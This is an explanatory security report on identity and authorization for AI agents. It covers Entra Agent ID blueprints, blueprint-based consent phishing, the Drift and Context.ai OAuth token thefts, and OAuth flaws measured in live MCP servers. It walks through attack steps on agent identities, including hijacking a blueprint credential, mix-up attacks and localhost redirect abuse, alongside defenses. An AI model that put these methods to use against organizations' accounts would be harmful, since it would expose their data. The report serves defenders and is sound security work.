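An ordinary application has one registration, held by its developer, and one identity in each organization that uses it. Agent ID adds another layer, as Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains.

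| Part | What it does | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Holds the credentials, declares the permissions agents need and sets which ones they can inherit | The application's registration |
| Blueprint principal | Represents the blueprint in one organization and holds the permissions approved there | The application's identity in that organization |
| Agent identity | Serves as one agent's account; a blueprint can have up to 250 per organization | None |
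| Agent user | Gives an agent an optional user account, for example with a mailbox | None |

The permissions that a blueprint declares have no effect until someone in the customer's organization approves them. An agent inherits a permission only if the blueprint allows inheritance and the organization has approved that permission for the blueprint principal. An administrator can also grant permissions to one agent directly. The agent's total is therefore

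$$P_{\text{agent}} = P_{\text{direct}} \cup (P_{\text{inheritable}} \cap P_{\text{approved}})$$

Reviewers can easily miss the permissions an agent inherits. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) found that these don't show up on the agent's own record, so a reviewer has to compare the blueprint's settings with the approvals on the blueprint principal to find them.

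### One approval, many agents

Suppose a software vendor publishes a blueprint for office assistants. A customer's administrator approves two inheritable permissions, one to read the staff directory and one to read calendars. The customer then creates three agents.

| Agent | Inherited permissions | Granted directly |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Directory, calendars | Read job applications |
| Finance | Directory, calendars | Read invoices |
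| Travel | Directory, calendars | None |

A fourth agent created later will inherit the same two permissions without another consent screen. If the travel agent then needs to read mail and the administrator grants that as an inheritable permission on the blueprint principal, the recruiting and finance agents can read mail too. Granting the permission directly to the travel agent would avoid this.

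The vendor also controls how these agents authenticate, because none of them has a credential of its own. To act as the finance agent, the vendor's software presents the blueprint's credential, receives a token for that agent and exchanges that token for one that gives access to the invoices. The same credential works for every agent made from the blueprint, in every organization. If the vendor has 40 customers with three agents each, anyone who steals the credential can act as all 120 agents.

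Much of this risk comes from ordinary applications, whose developers also hold credentials that work at every customer. Datadog Security Labs compares the risk to the Midnight Blizzard incident, in which attackers used a compromised application in one organization to gain high privileges in another. The agent version of the attack has so far only been demonstrated.

What's new is that one credential gives access to several identities, each with its own set of permissions. This adds nothing to the damage if the customer would otherwise have given all the permissions in the table to a single ordinary application, since a thief would reach the same data. It does add to the damage if the customer would otherwise have set up three applications with separate credentials, because the thief would have had to steal all three. Separate agent identities do help when only one agent's token leaks, because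 the travel agent's token can't open the invoices.

### What researchers have demonstrated

In June 2026 Datadog Security Labs staged an attack that crossed from a parent company to its subsidiary. The parent owned an agent blueprint for its personnel department, and the subsidiary had used it to create an agent that helps employees who are locked out of their accounts. Using an agent administrator's account they had taken over at the parent, the attacker added a credential to the blueprint and used it to act as the subsidiary's agent. That agent could issue temporary sign-in codes for any user, which let the attacker take over the account of the subsidiary's top administrator.

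The parent company had no agents of its own from this blueprint, so a review there could have made the blueprint look harmless. The subsidiary's administrator only had to approve the blueprint, and the two companies' systems needed no other link. But the demonstration assumes that the attacker already controls a powerful account and that the subsidiary has given an agent the ability to reset anyone's access.

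That month, Compass Security demonstrated a form of consent phishing that needed no such foothold. The attacker publishes a blueprint and persuades an administrator at another organization to approve it. Because the attacker holds the blueprint's credential, they can then create an agent inside the victim's organization, and the agent inherits the approved permissions. In the test, these included permission to modify the records of other applications, which could let the attacker take over those applications.

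The Compass result also suggests that agents can inherit more kinds of permission than Datadog Security Labs describes. Datadog mentions only delegated permissions, but the agent in the Compass test inherited an application-level permission, which isn't tied to any user's own access. Compass cautions that it did the research over about two weeks and that Microsoft's system is changing rapidly.

Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026), published in November, gave a name to consent phishing with blueprints. It attributes many of the opportunities for abuse to Agent ID's close resemblance to the older application model. Antipov (2026), in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, describes the findings in Russian. An administrator can approve a malicious blueprint for the whole organization, while an ordinary employee can delegate only access they already have. In its experiment, Proofpoint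 gained access to information about users and groups. It warned Microsoft before publishing, and there was no evidence that attackers had used the technique.

Compass Security and Proofpoint found that a blueprint principal always receives permission to create agents. Customers can't revoke that permission separately, and Compass Security saw it in tokens even when Microsoft's administration pages didn't list it. The permission is part of the design, since Microsoft documents creating and removing agents as a blueprint's job. After an attack, removing one malicious agent isn't enough if the attacker can use the blueprint to create another.

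### What Microsoft blocks

An outside blueprint needs one approval to enter the organization and then another to receive its permissions. The blueprint principal can't use most of those permissions itself. In Compass Security's tests, the principal's tokens carried only permissions for managing agents. An attacker can get around this limit by creating an agent.

Keeping credentials only on the blueprint also prevents one kind of takeover. With ordinary applications, an attacker inside a customer's organization can sometimes take over the application's local identity by adding a credential to it. In Agent ID, neither the blueprint principal nor the agent identities accept credentials.

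Microsoft also bars agents from some powerful roles, including Global Administrator, the highest in Entra. Agents can still be Exchange Administrators, who control the company's mail system. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity, and Microsoft blocked 97 of them. Many permissions carry little risk, but Compass Security classes six of the 944 that Microsoft allowed as dangerous, and one of those six has much the same effect as a blocked permission.

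Control over the agents themselves is fairly restricted. Compass Security ran about 460 tests of whether various roles and permissions could make security-relevant changes, and only 60 succeeded. Application Administrators, who were a target in CoPhish, had no control over agents. Blueprint owners, Agent ID Administrators and AI Administrators could make every blueprint change tested, including adding credentials.

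Asböck (2026) reports in *Permission update for the AI Administrator role in Entra ID* that AI Administrators can now approve delegated permissions for both applications and agents on behalf of an organization. This makes them more valuable targets for consent phishing.

Microsoft has been adding other protections. It scheduled two of them, Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents, for July and August 2026, according to its notice *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents*, which covers customers with Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 subscriptions. Conditional Access applies rules about when an account may sign in, and ID Protection looks for suspicious activity. In early July, Datadog Security Labs found that Microsoft's documentation still described all detections of risky agents as offline. *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent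 Access* (Nair, 2026) describes another feature, Dynamic Permissions, which is meant to limit agents to the permissions their tasks need.

### What customers can control

Datadog Security Labs recommends creating a local version of an outside blueprint where possible, because many safeguards work only for the organization that owns the blueprint.

| Safeguard | Own blueprint | Another company's blueprint |
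|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can add credentials | Yes | No, the publisher decides |
| Watch for new credentials | Yes | No, they don't appear in the customer's records |
| Replace password-like secrets with certificates or federated credentials | Yes | Only by asking the publisher |
| Limit the permissions that agents receive | Yes | Yes |
| Block agents from signing in | Yes | Yes |

Customers can partly check how an outside publisher protects its blueprint. Their sign-in logs show whether the blueprint authenticated with a secret, which is easier to leak than a certificate because developers often leave secrets in code. But the logs don't show a credential that an attacker has added but not yet used.

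Limiting permissions is therefore a customer's main protection against an outside publisher's mistakes. Compass Security advises against giving outside blueprints high-impact permissions without a clear need and suitable monitoring, and prefers delegated permissions to application-level ones. Before approving a blueprint, an administrator should check the publisher, the business purpose and the permissions requested. Proofpoint recommends restricting consent to outside blueprints and watching Entra's logs for new agents. An unexpected agent may be the first visible sign of an attack, because the consent screen and the blueprint's sign-in are both genuine.

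If an attack succeeds, defenders can also use the blueprint to stop all its agents at once, because disabling it prevents them from authenticating. A customer can remove an outside blueprint by deleting its blueprint principal. When Datadog Security Labs published its advice in July, administrators could disable agents and blueprints in Entra's admin center but had to delete them through an API. Conditional Access can also temporarily block every agent in the organization, including those that other companies' blueprints created, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities*. This blocks agents that aren't involved in the attack, but it gives investigators time to work out which blueprint is responsible.

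From November 4, 2026, Microsoft lets ordinary users create their own blueprints by default. Carius, in *Entra ID Agent Blueprint*, expects most companies to disallow this at first and saw a user create an agent a week before the announced date. An administrator can turn the setting off (Topedia Blog, *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra*, 2026), which would make it harder for someone with a stolen employee account to set up a malicious blueprint inside the company. It wouldn't stop BluePhishing, because that attacker creates the blueprint in their own organization and needs only the victim's consent.

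## What happens when a trusted application's tokens are stolen?

Consent phishing needs a malicious application, but a legitimate one can expose its users just as badly if an attacker breaks into the company that runs it. The attacker steals tokens that users have already approved, so no new consent screen appears. This happened to two companies with AI products, Salesloft in 2025 and Context.ai in 2026.

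### Why attackers go after the application

GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) reports that an attacker stole tokens that GitHub had issued to Heroku, which hosts applications, and Travis CI, which tests code. The attacker used them to download private code from dozens of organizations. GitHub didn't believe the attacker got the tokens from GitHub's own systems, because it doesn't store them in a usable form.

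A provider only has to recognize a token, so it can store a scrambled version that is useless to a thief, but an application needs a usable copy because it has to present the token. A company with thousands of customers may therefore hold thousands of working tokens.

GitHub discovered the theft after a second break-in. On April 12, 2022, it noticed someone using a stolen key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, to enter the systems of npm, a GitHub-owned service that distributes software packages. GitHub believed the attacker had found the key in the stolen private npm code. GitHub revoked the tokens that it and npm had given the two applications, and asked Heroku and Travis CI to revoke the rest.

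### The Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It passes information to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests.

The main dates come from Salesloft's *Trust Center* and Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

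| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | An attacker has access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloads code |
| Not published | The attacker takes customers' OAuth tokens from Drift's AWS environment |
| August 8 to 18 | The attacker uses the tokens to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts |
| August 9 | The attacker reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
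| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| August 28 | Google confirms the email access; it revokes the Drift Email tokens in response |
| September 5 to 16 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

Drift had permission to read all of a customer's accounts and sales opportunities, and to read, create and edit its contacts, sales leads and support cases, according to SlashID's *Access tokens strike again, the Salesloft Drift breach* (2025). Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker mainly wanted credentials, because the attacker searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other services. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the data contained victims' secrets, according to AJC's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025).

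Cloudflare, which used Drift to let website visitors contact it, was one of the victims. Cloudflare (2025) found that the attacker had copied the text of its support cases, though not the attachments. Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into these cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text and replaced them all, but saw no suspicious activity involving them. The theft therefore exposed Cloudflare's customers too, including any who had never used Drift.

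### One store of tokens, hundreds of customers

The attacker didn't need to break into Salesforce or each customer's systems. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that the tokens were on Salesloft's side of the connection, though customers probably thought of Drift as just an approved application in Salesforce. Each customer's Salesforce data was therefore only as safe as Salesloft's cloud systems. SpecterOps speculates about some details of the attack, but this point follows from Salesloft's own account.

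The theft spread beyond Salesforce because Drift also held tokens for other services. Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*. Salesloft initially said the theft hadn't affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. Google then found that email had also been accessed, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The email tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not to the rest of the company's mail.

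Google counted more than 700 organizations as potentially affected, not as confirmed victims of theft. They include Okta, which sells sign-in software and blocked the attacker. By the time CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that the campaign involved them.

CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* notes that Salesloft's September update didn't explain how the attacker got into the GitHub account or why Drift's cloud environment held the tokens.

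Central control made the response easier. Salesloft replaced the OAuth client keys it managed, which invalidated all the affected tokens at once. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

A similar theft followed in late October 2025, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, and used them to access its customers' Salesforce data. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that more than 200 organizations' tokens were at risk.

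### The Vercel breach

Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite for consumers in June 2025. The suite's agents could build documents and presentations, and users could let them act in other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, signed up with a work Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself wasn't a Context.ai customer.

In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the environment down. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. The shutdown couldn't invalidate those tokens, because Google had issued them.

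According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used access gained from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there reached the employee's Vercel account and some of Vercel's internal systems. Vercel disclosed the breach on April 19 and closed the incident on October 16. It hasn't explained how the attacker turned access through one application into control of the whole Google account.

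The attacker read environment variables, the settings that customers store with Vercel for their websites. These can include database passwords and keys to other services. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it later. The attacker obtained variables without that mark from a limited subset of customers, and Vercel later found a small number of additional compromised accounts.

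Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem* reports no evidence that the attacker accessed the variables marked as sensitive. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket to confirm that the attacker hadn't compromised its published software packages. A malicious change to those packages could have reached many more people than the stolen variables did. Vercel found a few other customer accounts with signs of compromise but believes those cases are unrelated.

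### What the companies state and what others infer

Context.ai and Vercel agree on the basic sequence, but outside reports add claims with much weaker support. The security company Hudson Rock found that malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* calls the infection a "likely point of origin". Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) labels the same explanation "confirmed" and cites Context.ai's bulletin, but Context.ai's April 19 statement doesn't mention malware. The infection came a month before Context.ai found the intruder, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish it.

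| Claim | Who makes it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder took users' tokens from Context.ai | Context.ai | The company considers it likely |
| Vercel's settings let the employee grant broad access | Context.ai | Context.ai says this "appears" to be so; Vercel's bulletin doesn't address it |
| Malware on an employee's computer led to the breach | Hudson Rock | Inferred from a separate infection record |
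| AI helped the attacker move faster | Vercel's chief executive | A suspicion based on the attacker's speed and knowledge |
| A customer's key had leaked by April 10 | One Vercel customer | A single report, nine days before disclosure |
| A seller on a criminal forum has Vercel's data | The seller | Unverified |

Context.ai also has an interest in pointing to Vercel's settings, since this shifts some of the responsibility away from itself. But the two explanations are compatible, because Context.ai lost the token and the employee's approval determined how much access the token gave.

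### Which safeguards would have changed the result?

#### Binding tokens to the client

Okta and Zscaler, another security company, both used Drift, and the attacker had a token for each. Okta had limited its Salesforce connections to particular internet addresses, so Salesforce blocked the attacker's attempt to use Okta's token from elsewhere. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this limit the most important control in preventing a breach. Zscaler had no such limit and lost customer contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases.

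This is the best evidence for any safeguard in the two cases, because the same attacker tried the same method on both companies. But address limits take a lot of work to set up, and many services don't offer them. Okta also recommends cryptographically binding each token to its client, which would probably have stopped a copied Google token from working at Vercel too. Okta sells products that support binding, but the recommendation makes sense on its merits. Neither measure is complete, because an attacker who controls the application's own servers may be able to use the tokens from there.

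#### Expiry and removal

Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July 2025 for unrelated reasons, but the Drift token still worked in August. The company planned to retire the token by the end of that month, after confirming that nothing still depended on it. If Zscaler had revoked the grant when it stopped using Drift, the token would not have worked for the attacker.

A 30-day limit on unused tokens might not have been quick enough. The attack began on August 8, so the limit would have protected Zscaler throughout only if Drift had last used the token on or before July 9. It wouldn't have helped companies that were still using Drift. A fixed end date might have helped at Vercel, depending on when the employee approved the suite, but neither company has published that date.

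#### Narrower permissions

Narrower permissions could have greatly limited the Drift theft. According to SlashID, Drift created and updated leads and contacts in Salesforce, and recorded chats and meetings there. None of this obviously requires access to years of support cases. The attacker took only case data from Cloudflare, so if Drift hadn't been able to read cases, the same token would have exposed none of it. Some customers may have wanted Drift to open new cases, but an application can create a record without being able to read everyone else's.

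The effect at Vercel is harder to judge because Context.ai's "Allow All" description doesn't identify the individual scopes, and how the attacker got from the token to control of the employee's account remains unexplained. A grant limited to a few chosen files would have given the attacker much less access, but it would also have prevented the agents from doing some of the work Context.ai advertised.

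#### Administrator approval

An approval requirement would have been most useful at Vercel, where the employee seems to have been able to connect a consumer product to company data without anyone else's agreement. An administrator could have refused the connection or asked for fewer permissions.

Approval alone would probably have changed little in Drift's case, because companies had deliberately chosen the product from an established supplier. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably those of hundreds of other companies. A questionnaire covers what a supplier says about its security, so it can't detect an attacker who breaks in later. To reduce the damage, administrators would also have had to limit what Drift could read.

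#### Monitoring

Monitoring could have helped if it had flagged the attacker's first sign-in from an unfamiliar address. The attacker entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of August 12, retrieved some case data the next day, and ran the main export on August 17. An alert at the first sign-in would have given Cloudflare about four and a half days to stop that export. The export took just over three minutes, so an alarm triggered by its size would probably have come too late.

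Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on August 23. Salesforce warned Zscaler a week after the campaign ended. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) confirms that the August 20 revocation had already cut off the attacker's access through Drift. Companies still had to find and replace the passwords and keys in the copied data.

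Context.ai's monitoring detected the intruder but not the token theft. The safer response to a break-in is to assume the intruder has copied every token within reach and revoke them all, as Google advised Drift's customers to do. This might have protected Vercel, depending on how quickly the attacker acted. Trend Micro dates the first use of the stolen token to March, the same month Context.ai discovered the break-in.

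#### Fewer tokens in one place

Even with these measures, a supplier that holds tokens for hundreds of companies is still an attractive target. AI agents could make these collections of tokens more valuable, because an agent that works across someone's mail, files and calendar needs access to all of them. Context.ai has closed its consumer product and now sells only software that runs in each customer's own environment. If the tokens stay there too, an attacker can't collect them all by breaking into Context.ai, but each customer has to protect its own tokens.

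## How did the Model Context Protocol adopt OAuth, and how well is it implemented?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) launched in November 2024 without requiring any authentication. Its maintainers have since added most of OAuth's protections in four revisions, but many servers haven't adopted them. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that two in five of the servers they located let anyone use their tools, and that every OAuth server they could test from start to finish had at least one flaw.

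### From no authentication to OAuth

The first version of MCP was mainly for connecting an AI application to a server running on the same computer. The application starts that server itself, so the two can reasonably trust each other. But a server on the internet can receive requests from anyone who knows its address.

| Revision | Main change to authorization | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
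| November 2024 | None required | |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1, with PKCE for every client | Remote servers had no standard way to let users grant access |
| June 2025 | Separate authorization servers and audience checks | Developers had to build their own authorization systems, and a token could work at the wrong server |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents | Automatic registration created endless records and gave no proof of who the client was |
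| July 2026 | Issuer checks; dynamic registration deprecated | A malicious authorization server could obtain codes that another server had issued |

The March 2025 revision drew criticism within days. Clients had to look for the authorization server's details at the MCP server's own address, so in practice the MCP server also had to act as the authorization server. Parecki (2025) pointed out in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* that OAuth has long allowed two unrelated services to fill these roles. *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec* (den.dev) adds that developers had to write the OAuth exchange, including PKCE, from scratch, although most of them aren't security experts.

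Parecki's solution was for each MCP server to publish a short document naming its authorization server. A client that has only the MCP server's address can use this document to find the authorization server and begin the usual OAuth exchange. The company behind the MCP server can therefore buy an authorization server or reuse its existing sign-in system. PayPal had already done something similar: its MCP server had its own authorization address, which immediately redirected users to PayPal's ordinary sign-in page, and the client needed no special handling for the extra step.

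The June 2025 revision adopted this design. It also required clients to name the MCP server they want a token for, and MCP servers to reject tokens issued for any other service. Parecki had warned against giving a client one token that works at both the MCP server and the company's regular API.

### Any client may meet any server

The next problem was registration. In ordinary OAuth, a developer decides which services an application will connect to and registers it with each one. In MCP, users commonly choose the server themselves by pasting its address into their AI application, so the application's developer and the server's operator may never have heard of each other's software. Parecki compares this to email, where Mozilla can't register its Thunderbird program with every mail server in the world.

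The number of combinations grows quickly. When the November 2025 revision came out, the MCP registry listed about 2,000 servers, according to Parecki (2025), in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec*. If 50 AI applications had to register with all of them, and each server used a different authorization server, their developers would need

$$50 \times 2{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

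registrations. Each new server would add another 50, and some servers don't exist yet when an application ships.

An authorization server can't skip registration, because it needs a name to show on the consent screen and a redirect address to send the code to. If an attacker supplies both, users may see the name of an assistant they trust and approve the request, which sends the code to the attacker. The security of a registration method therefore depends on how far the authorization server can trust the name and address it receives.

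### What each registration method proves

With *pre-registration*, the developer signs in to the provider's website and registers the application. The provider can then link the client to a developer's account and investigate if something goes wrong. Registration doesn't prove that the developer is honest, as the fake publishers in Microsoft's partner program showed. In MCP, users can also register a client themselves and copy its details into the application, but few will want to do that for every server.

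*Dynamic client registration* automates the process. The client sends its name and redirect addresses to a public registration address and receives an identifier. It can't authenticate first because it is still unknown to the authorization server. Parecki warned in April 2025 that this leaves "no paper trail" showing who developed the client, and expected most commercial providers to refuse it for their main APIs.

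The method also creates a lot of administrative work. As the Model Context Protocol's maintainers explained in August 2025, someone who uses Claude Desktop on a Windows computer and a Mac ends up with two registrations, so an administrator may see hundreds of records for one application. The authorization server can't safely tell a client that its identifier has expired. If the server deletes an old registration, the client keeps using the old identifier and the user may be unable to sign in. Some clients avoid this by registering again at every sign-in, which adds more records.

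*Client ID metadata documents* replace the registration request with a web page that the developer controls:

1. The developer publishes a document at a secure web address, listing the application's name and redirect addresses.
2. The client uses that web address as its identifier.
3. The authorization server fetches the document. It checks that the identifier in the document matches the web address and that the document lists the redirect address in the request.
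4. The authorization server shows the application's name on the consent screen, and the exchange continues as usual.

This gives the authorization server evidence that whoever controls the domain chose the name and redirect addresses. All copies of an application share one identifier, so an administrator can allow or block them all at once. In our example, the 50 developers would publish 50 documents, regardless of the number of servers.

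| Method | What the authorization server can establish | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | A known account registered these details | Whether the account holder is honest |
| Dynamic registration | Someone submitted these details | Who submitted them |
| Metadata document | The owner of this domain published these details | Whether the owner is honest, or whether a desktop program is the real one |

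Controlling a domain is fairly easy, since an attacker can buy one with a plausible name and publish an accurate metadata document there. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) lets each server's operator decide which domains to accept. An open server can accept any domain, while a protected one can accept only domains it trusts. An operator that accepts every domain gets the convenience of metadata documents but little protection from malicious clients.

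Metadata documents also create a new risk, because the authorization server has to fetch an address that a stranger supplied. That address might lead to a private administration page on the provider's network. Carleton and Parecki recommend that the server check where the address leads and wait until the user has signed in before fetching it.

The November 2025 revision recommended metadata documents and made dynamic registration optional. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client that supports every method should first try pre-registered details, if it has them, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration. If none of these works, it should ask the user for the details.

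### The weakness of localhost

The authorization server can send the code to a website at the site's own domain, but a desktop application usually receives it at a *localhost* address, which refers to the user's own computer. Every computer has the same localhost address, so it doesn't identify any particular program.

A malicious program on the user's computer can therefore present the metadata address of a well-known application and wait for the authorization code at a localhost address. The authorization server fetches the genuine document and shows the user the genuine name. If the user approves, the malicious program receives the code. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the malicious program started the exchange and has the verifier. Dynamic registration has the same weakness.

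The attack is harder to carry out than sending a phishing link, since the attacker first has to get a program running on the victim's computer. An attacker who has done that may have other ways to steal data, but a genuine consent screen can also give them access to online accounts that aren't stored on the computer.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires authorization servers to clearly display the host name of the redirect address and recommends an additional warning for clients that redirect only to localhost. This warning also appears for legitimate desktop applications, so users can't rely on it to identify the program requesting access. It is most useful to users who haven't just tried to connect a program.

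For a stronger defense, the application's developer can run a service that signs a short-lived statement for each genuine copy. The authorization server then checks the signature. Carleton and Parecki note that an attacker might still relay requests to the developer's signing service. Having the operating system confirm that the program is genuine would be harder to defeat, but not every platform offers this.

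### Which server sent the code?

The July 2026 revision deals with malicious authorization servers. An ordinary application may use one or two authorization servers that its developer chose, while an MCP client may connect to dozens over its lifetime, and an attacker may run one of them. In a *mix-up attack*, the attacker confuses the client about which authorization server it is using, and the client sends the attacker an authorization code issued by an honest server. PKCE doesn't prevent this because the client sends the verifier along with the code.

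To prevent this, the client records the authorization server's identity, called the *issuer*, before it sends the user there. The honest server includes its own issuer in its reply. If the two don't match exactly, the client must not send the code anywhere.

This works only if the honest server includes its issuer, which the Model Context Protocol recommends but doesn't yet require. When a reply lacks an issuer, the client must reject it if the server has announced that it includes one, and otherwise goes ahead without the check. The maintainers expect to make the issuer compulsory in a later revision.

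The revision also ties a client's registered credentials to the authorization server that issued them. If an MCP server switches to a different authorization server, the client must register again and must not send the old credentials to the new server. Clients that identify themselves with metadata documents are exempt, because the same web address can identify them to any authorization server.

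Finally, the maintainers deprecated dynamic registration. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so dynamic registration will remain in the protocol until at least July 2027. Existing servers can keep offering it, and clients may still need it for authorization servers that don't support metadata documents.

### An employer's decision

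The November 2025 revision also gave companies an optional way to avoid individual consent screens. Without it, when an employee connects ChatGPT to the company's account with Asana, a project-management service, the employer can see in its sign-in system that the employee signed in to Asana, but not that ChatGPT now has access. Under the extension, which Parecki describes, ChatGPT first requests permission from the employer's sign-in system to reach Asana. If company policy allows it, the system issues a temporary token that ChatGPT exchanges for an access token. Administrators can see and end these connections in one place.

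Parecki works for Okta, which sells such sign-in systems. The extension does address a real gap, similar to the one that let a Vercel employee connect a consumer AI product to a work account. But it covers only connections where both the client and the authorization server support it, and it doesn't cover the employee's own accounts.

### Where OAuth remains optional

Authorization is optional under the July 2026 revision, and servers reached over the web *should* follow the OAuth rules if they support it. A server that offers only public information, such as weather forecasts, may not need to identify its users. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory for web connections since March 2025, which overstates the current rule.

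Servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the AI application should not use MCP's OAuth process. Instead, they take credentials from their environment, the settings a computer passes to a program when it starts. For example, a user might create an access key on a code-hosting site and paste it into the AI application's settings. MCP shows no consent screen in this case, and step-up authorization doesn't apply. The key's permissions and lifetime depend entirely on what the user chose and what the site allows.

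### What the scan of live servers found

Zhou and colleagues used two search engines that index internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one an MCP greeting, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that only one was not an MCP server.

| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
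| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers counted in the first row, and most appeared to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. The share of servers that expose private data is therefore probably lower than two in five. One of the servers they looked at was a company's internal customer database, which had been put online without authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected to it could search more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

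In the second part of the study, the researchers connected to 119 OAuth servers with an ordinary MCP client, recorded the traffic and checked for nine types of flaw. Some checks only required reading the traffic, while others involved sending slightly altered requests. The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone else's data. Their software raised 379 alerts, and they confirmed 325 by hand.

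All 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw, and 39 of them had flaws in three or more of the four categories.

| Category | Servers affected | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | 115 (96.6%) | 114 accepted any redirect address from an anonymous client; 12 accepted identifiers they had never issued |
| Clients that can't keep a secret | 102 (85.7%) | 81 didn't properly enforce PKCE; 72 didn't show users where the code would go |
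| Common OAuth mistakes | 34 (28.6%) | 28 checked the redirect address too loosely; 6 accepted a code twice; 3 had weak protection against forged requests |
| Passing users on to another service | 18 (15.1%) | 12 required PKCE for the first exchange but not the second; 7 trusted return addresses that an attacker could alter |

The counts for individual flaws add up to 335, so either one of those counts or the total of 325 is slightly off. The difference is too small to change the overall findings.

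The most common flaw lets an attacker register a malicious client anonymously, which makes consent phishing easier. Microsoft and Google would at least require a developer account.

Other flaws become more serious in combination. Zhou and colleagues found a server that checked redirect addresses too loosely and didn't enforce PKCE, so an attacker with a stolen authorization code could take over the victim's access to documents and projects. They reported the confirmed flaws that had practical consequences to the affected companies. Their disclosures led to nine entries in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, seven of which involved open registration.

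### How far the results apply

The 119 servers are a small and unusual part of the OAuth servers in the scan. Testing had to be largely automatic, so Zhou and colleagues started with the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration and removed those they couldn't use:

| Step | Servers |
|---|---|
| OAuth servers found | 2,428 |
| Advertised dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| Removed as duplicates | −387 |
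| Removed because they needed no authentication after all | −32 |
| Removed as untestable | −573 |
| Removed because they replied without any user action | −7 |
| Tested | 119 |

The flaw rates therefore don't describe all MCP servers, or even all those that use OAuth. The 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise dynamic registration probably don't have the most common flaw, since attackers have no open registration to abuse. Of the untestable servers, 316 had strict company access controls and may well be better protected than the servers that were tested. The search engines could also have missed servers behind firewalls.

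The 96.6% figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the sample. They selected servers that supported dynamic registration, then counted a server as flawed if it let an unknown client register any redirect address. Accepting unknown clients is the purpose of dynamic registration. A server can limit the danger by allowing only certain kinds of redirect address, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, but it then rejects some legitimate clients unknown to its operator. An open server that accepts every metadata document has a similar problem, although the attacker has to use a domain that others can identify and block.

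The PKCE failures are harder to excuse, because MCP requires authorization servers to follow OAuth 2.1, including its PKCE rule. At least 102 of the 119 servers had a flaw other than the registration flaws. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers often built just enough of OAuth to make connections work and left out the security checks. A missing check is easy to overlook because honest users can still sign in.

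The study came out in May 2026, before the maintainers deprecated dynamic registration. Repeating it in 2027 could show whether servers are moving to metadata documents, but testers would also need to check which domains those servers accept.

### Are MCP servers worse than other OAuth servers?

Flawed OAuth servers were common before MCP. *OAuch* (Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2022) presented a tool that measured how well sign-in providers followed OAuth's security rules, and found that none fully protected against every known threat. According to Zhou and colleagues, 97 of the 100 providers in that study had no defense against at least one threat. Philippaerts and colleagues checked their results by trying four kinds of attack, and the tool's predictions were wrong in about 1.5% of cases in each direction.

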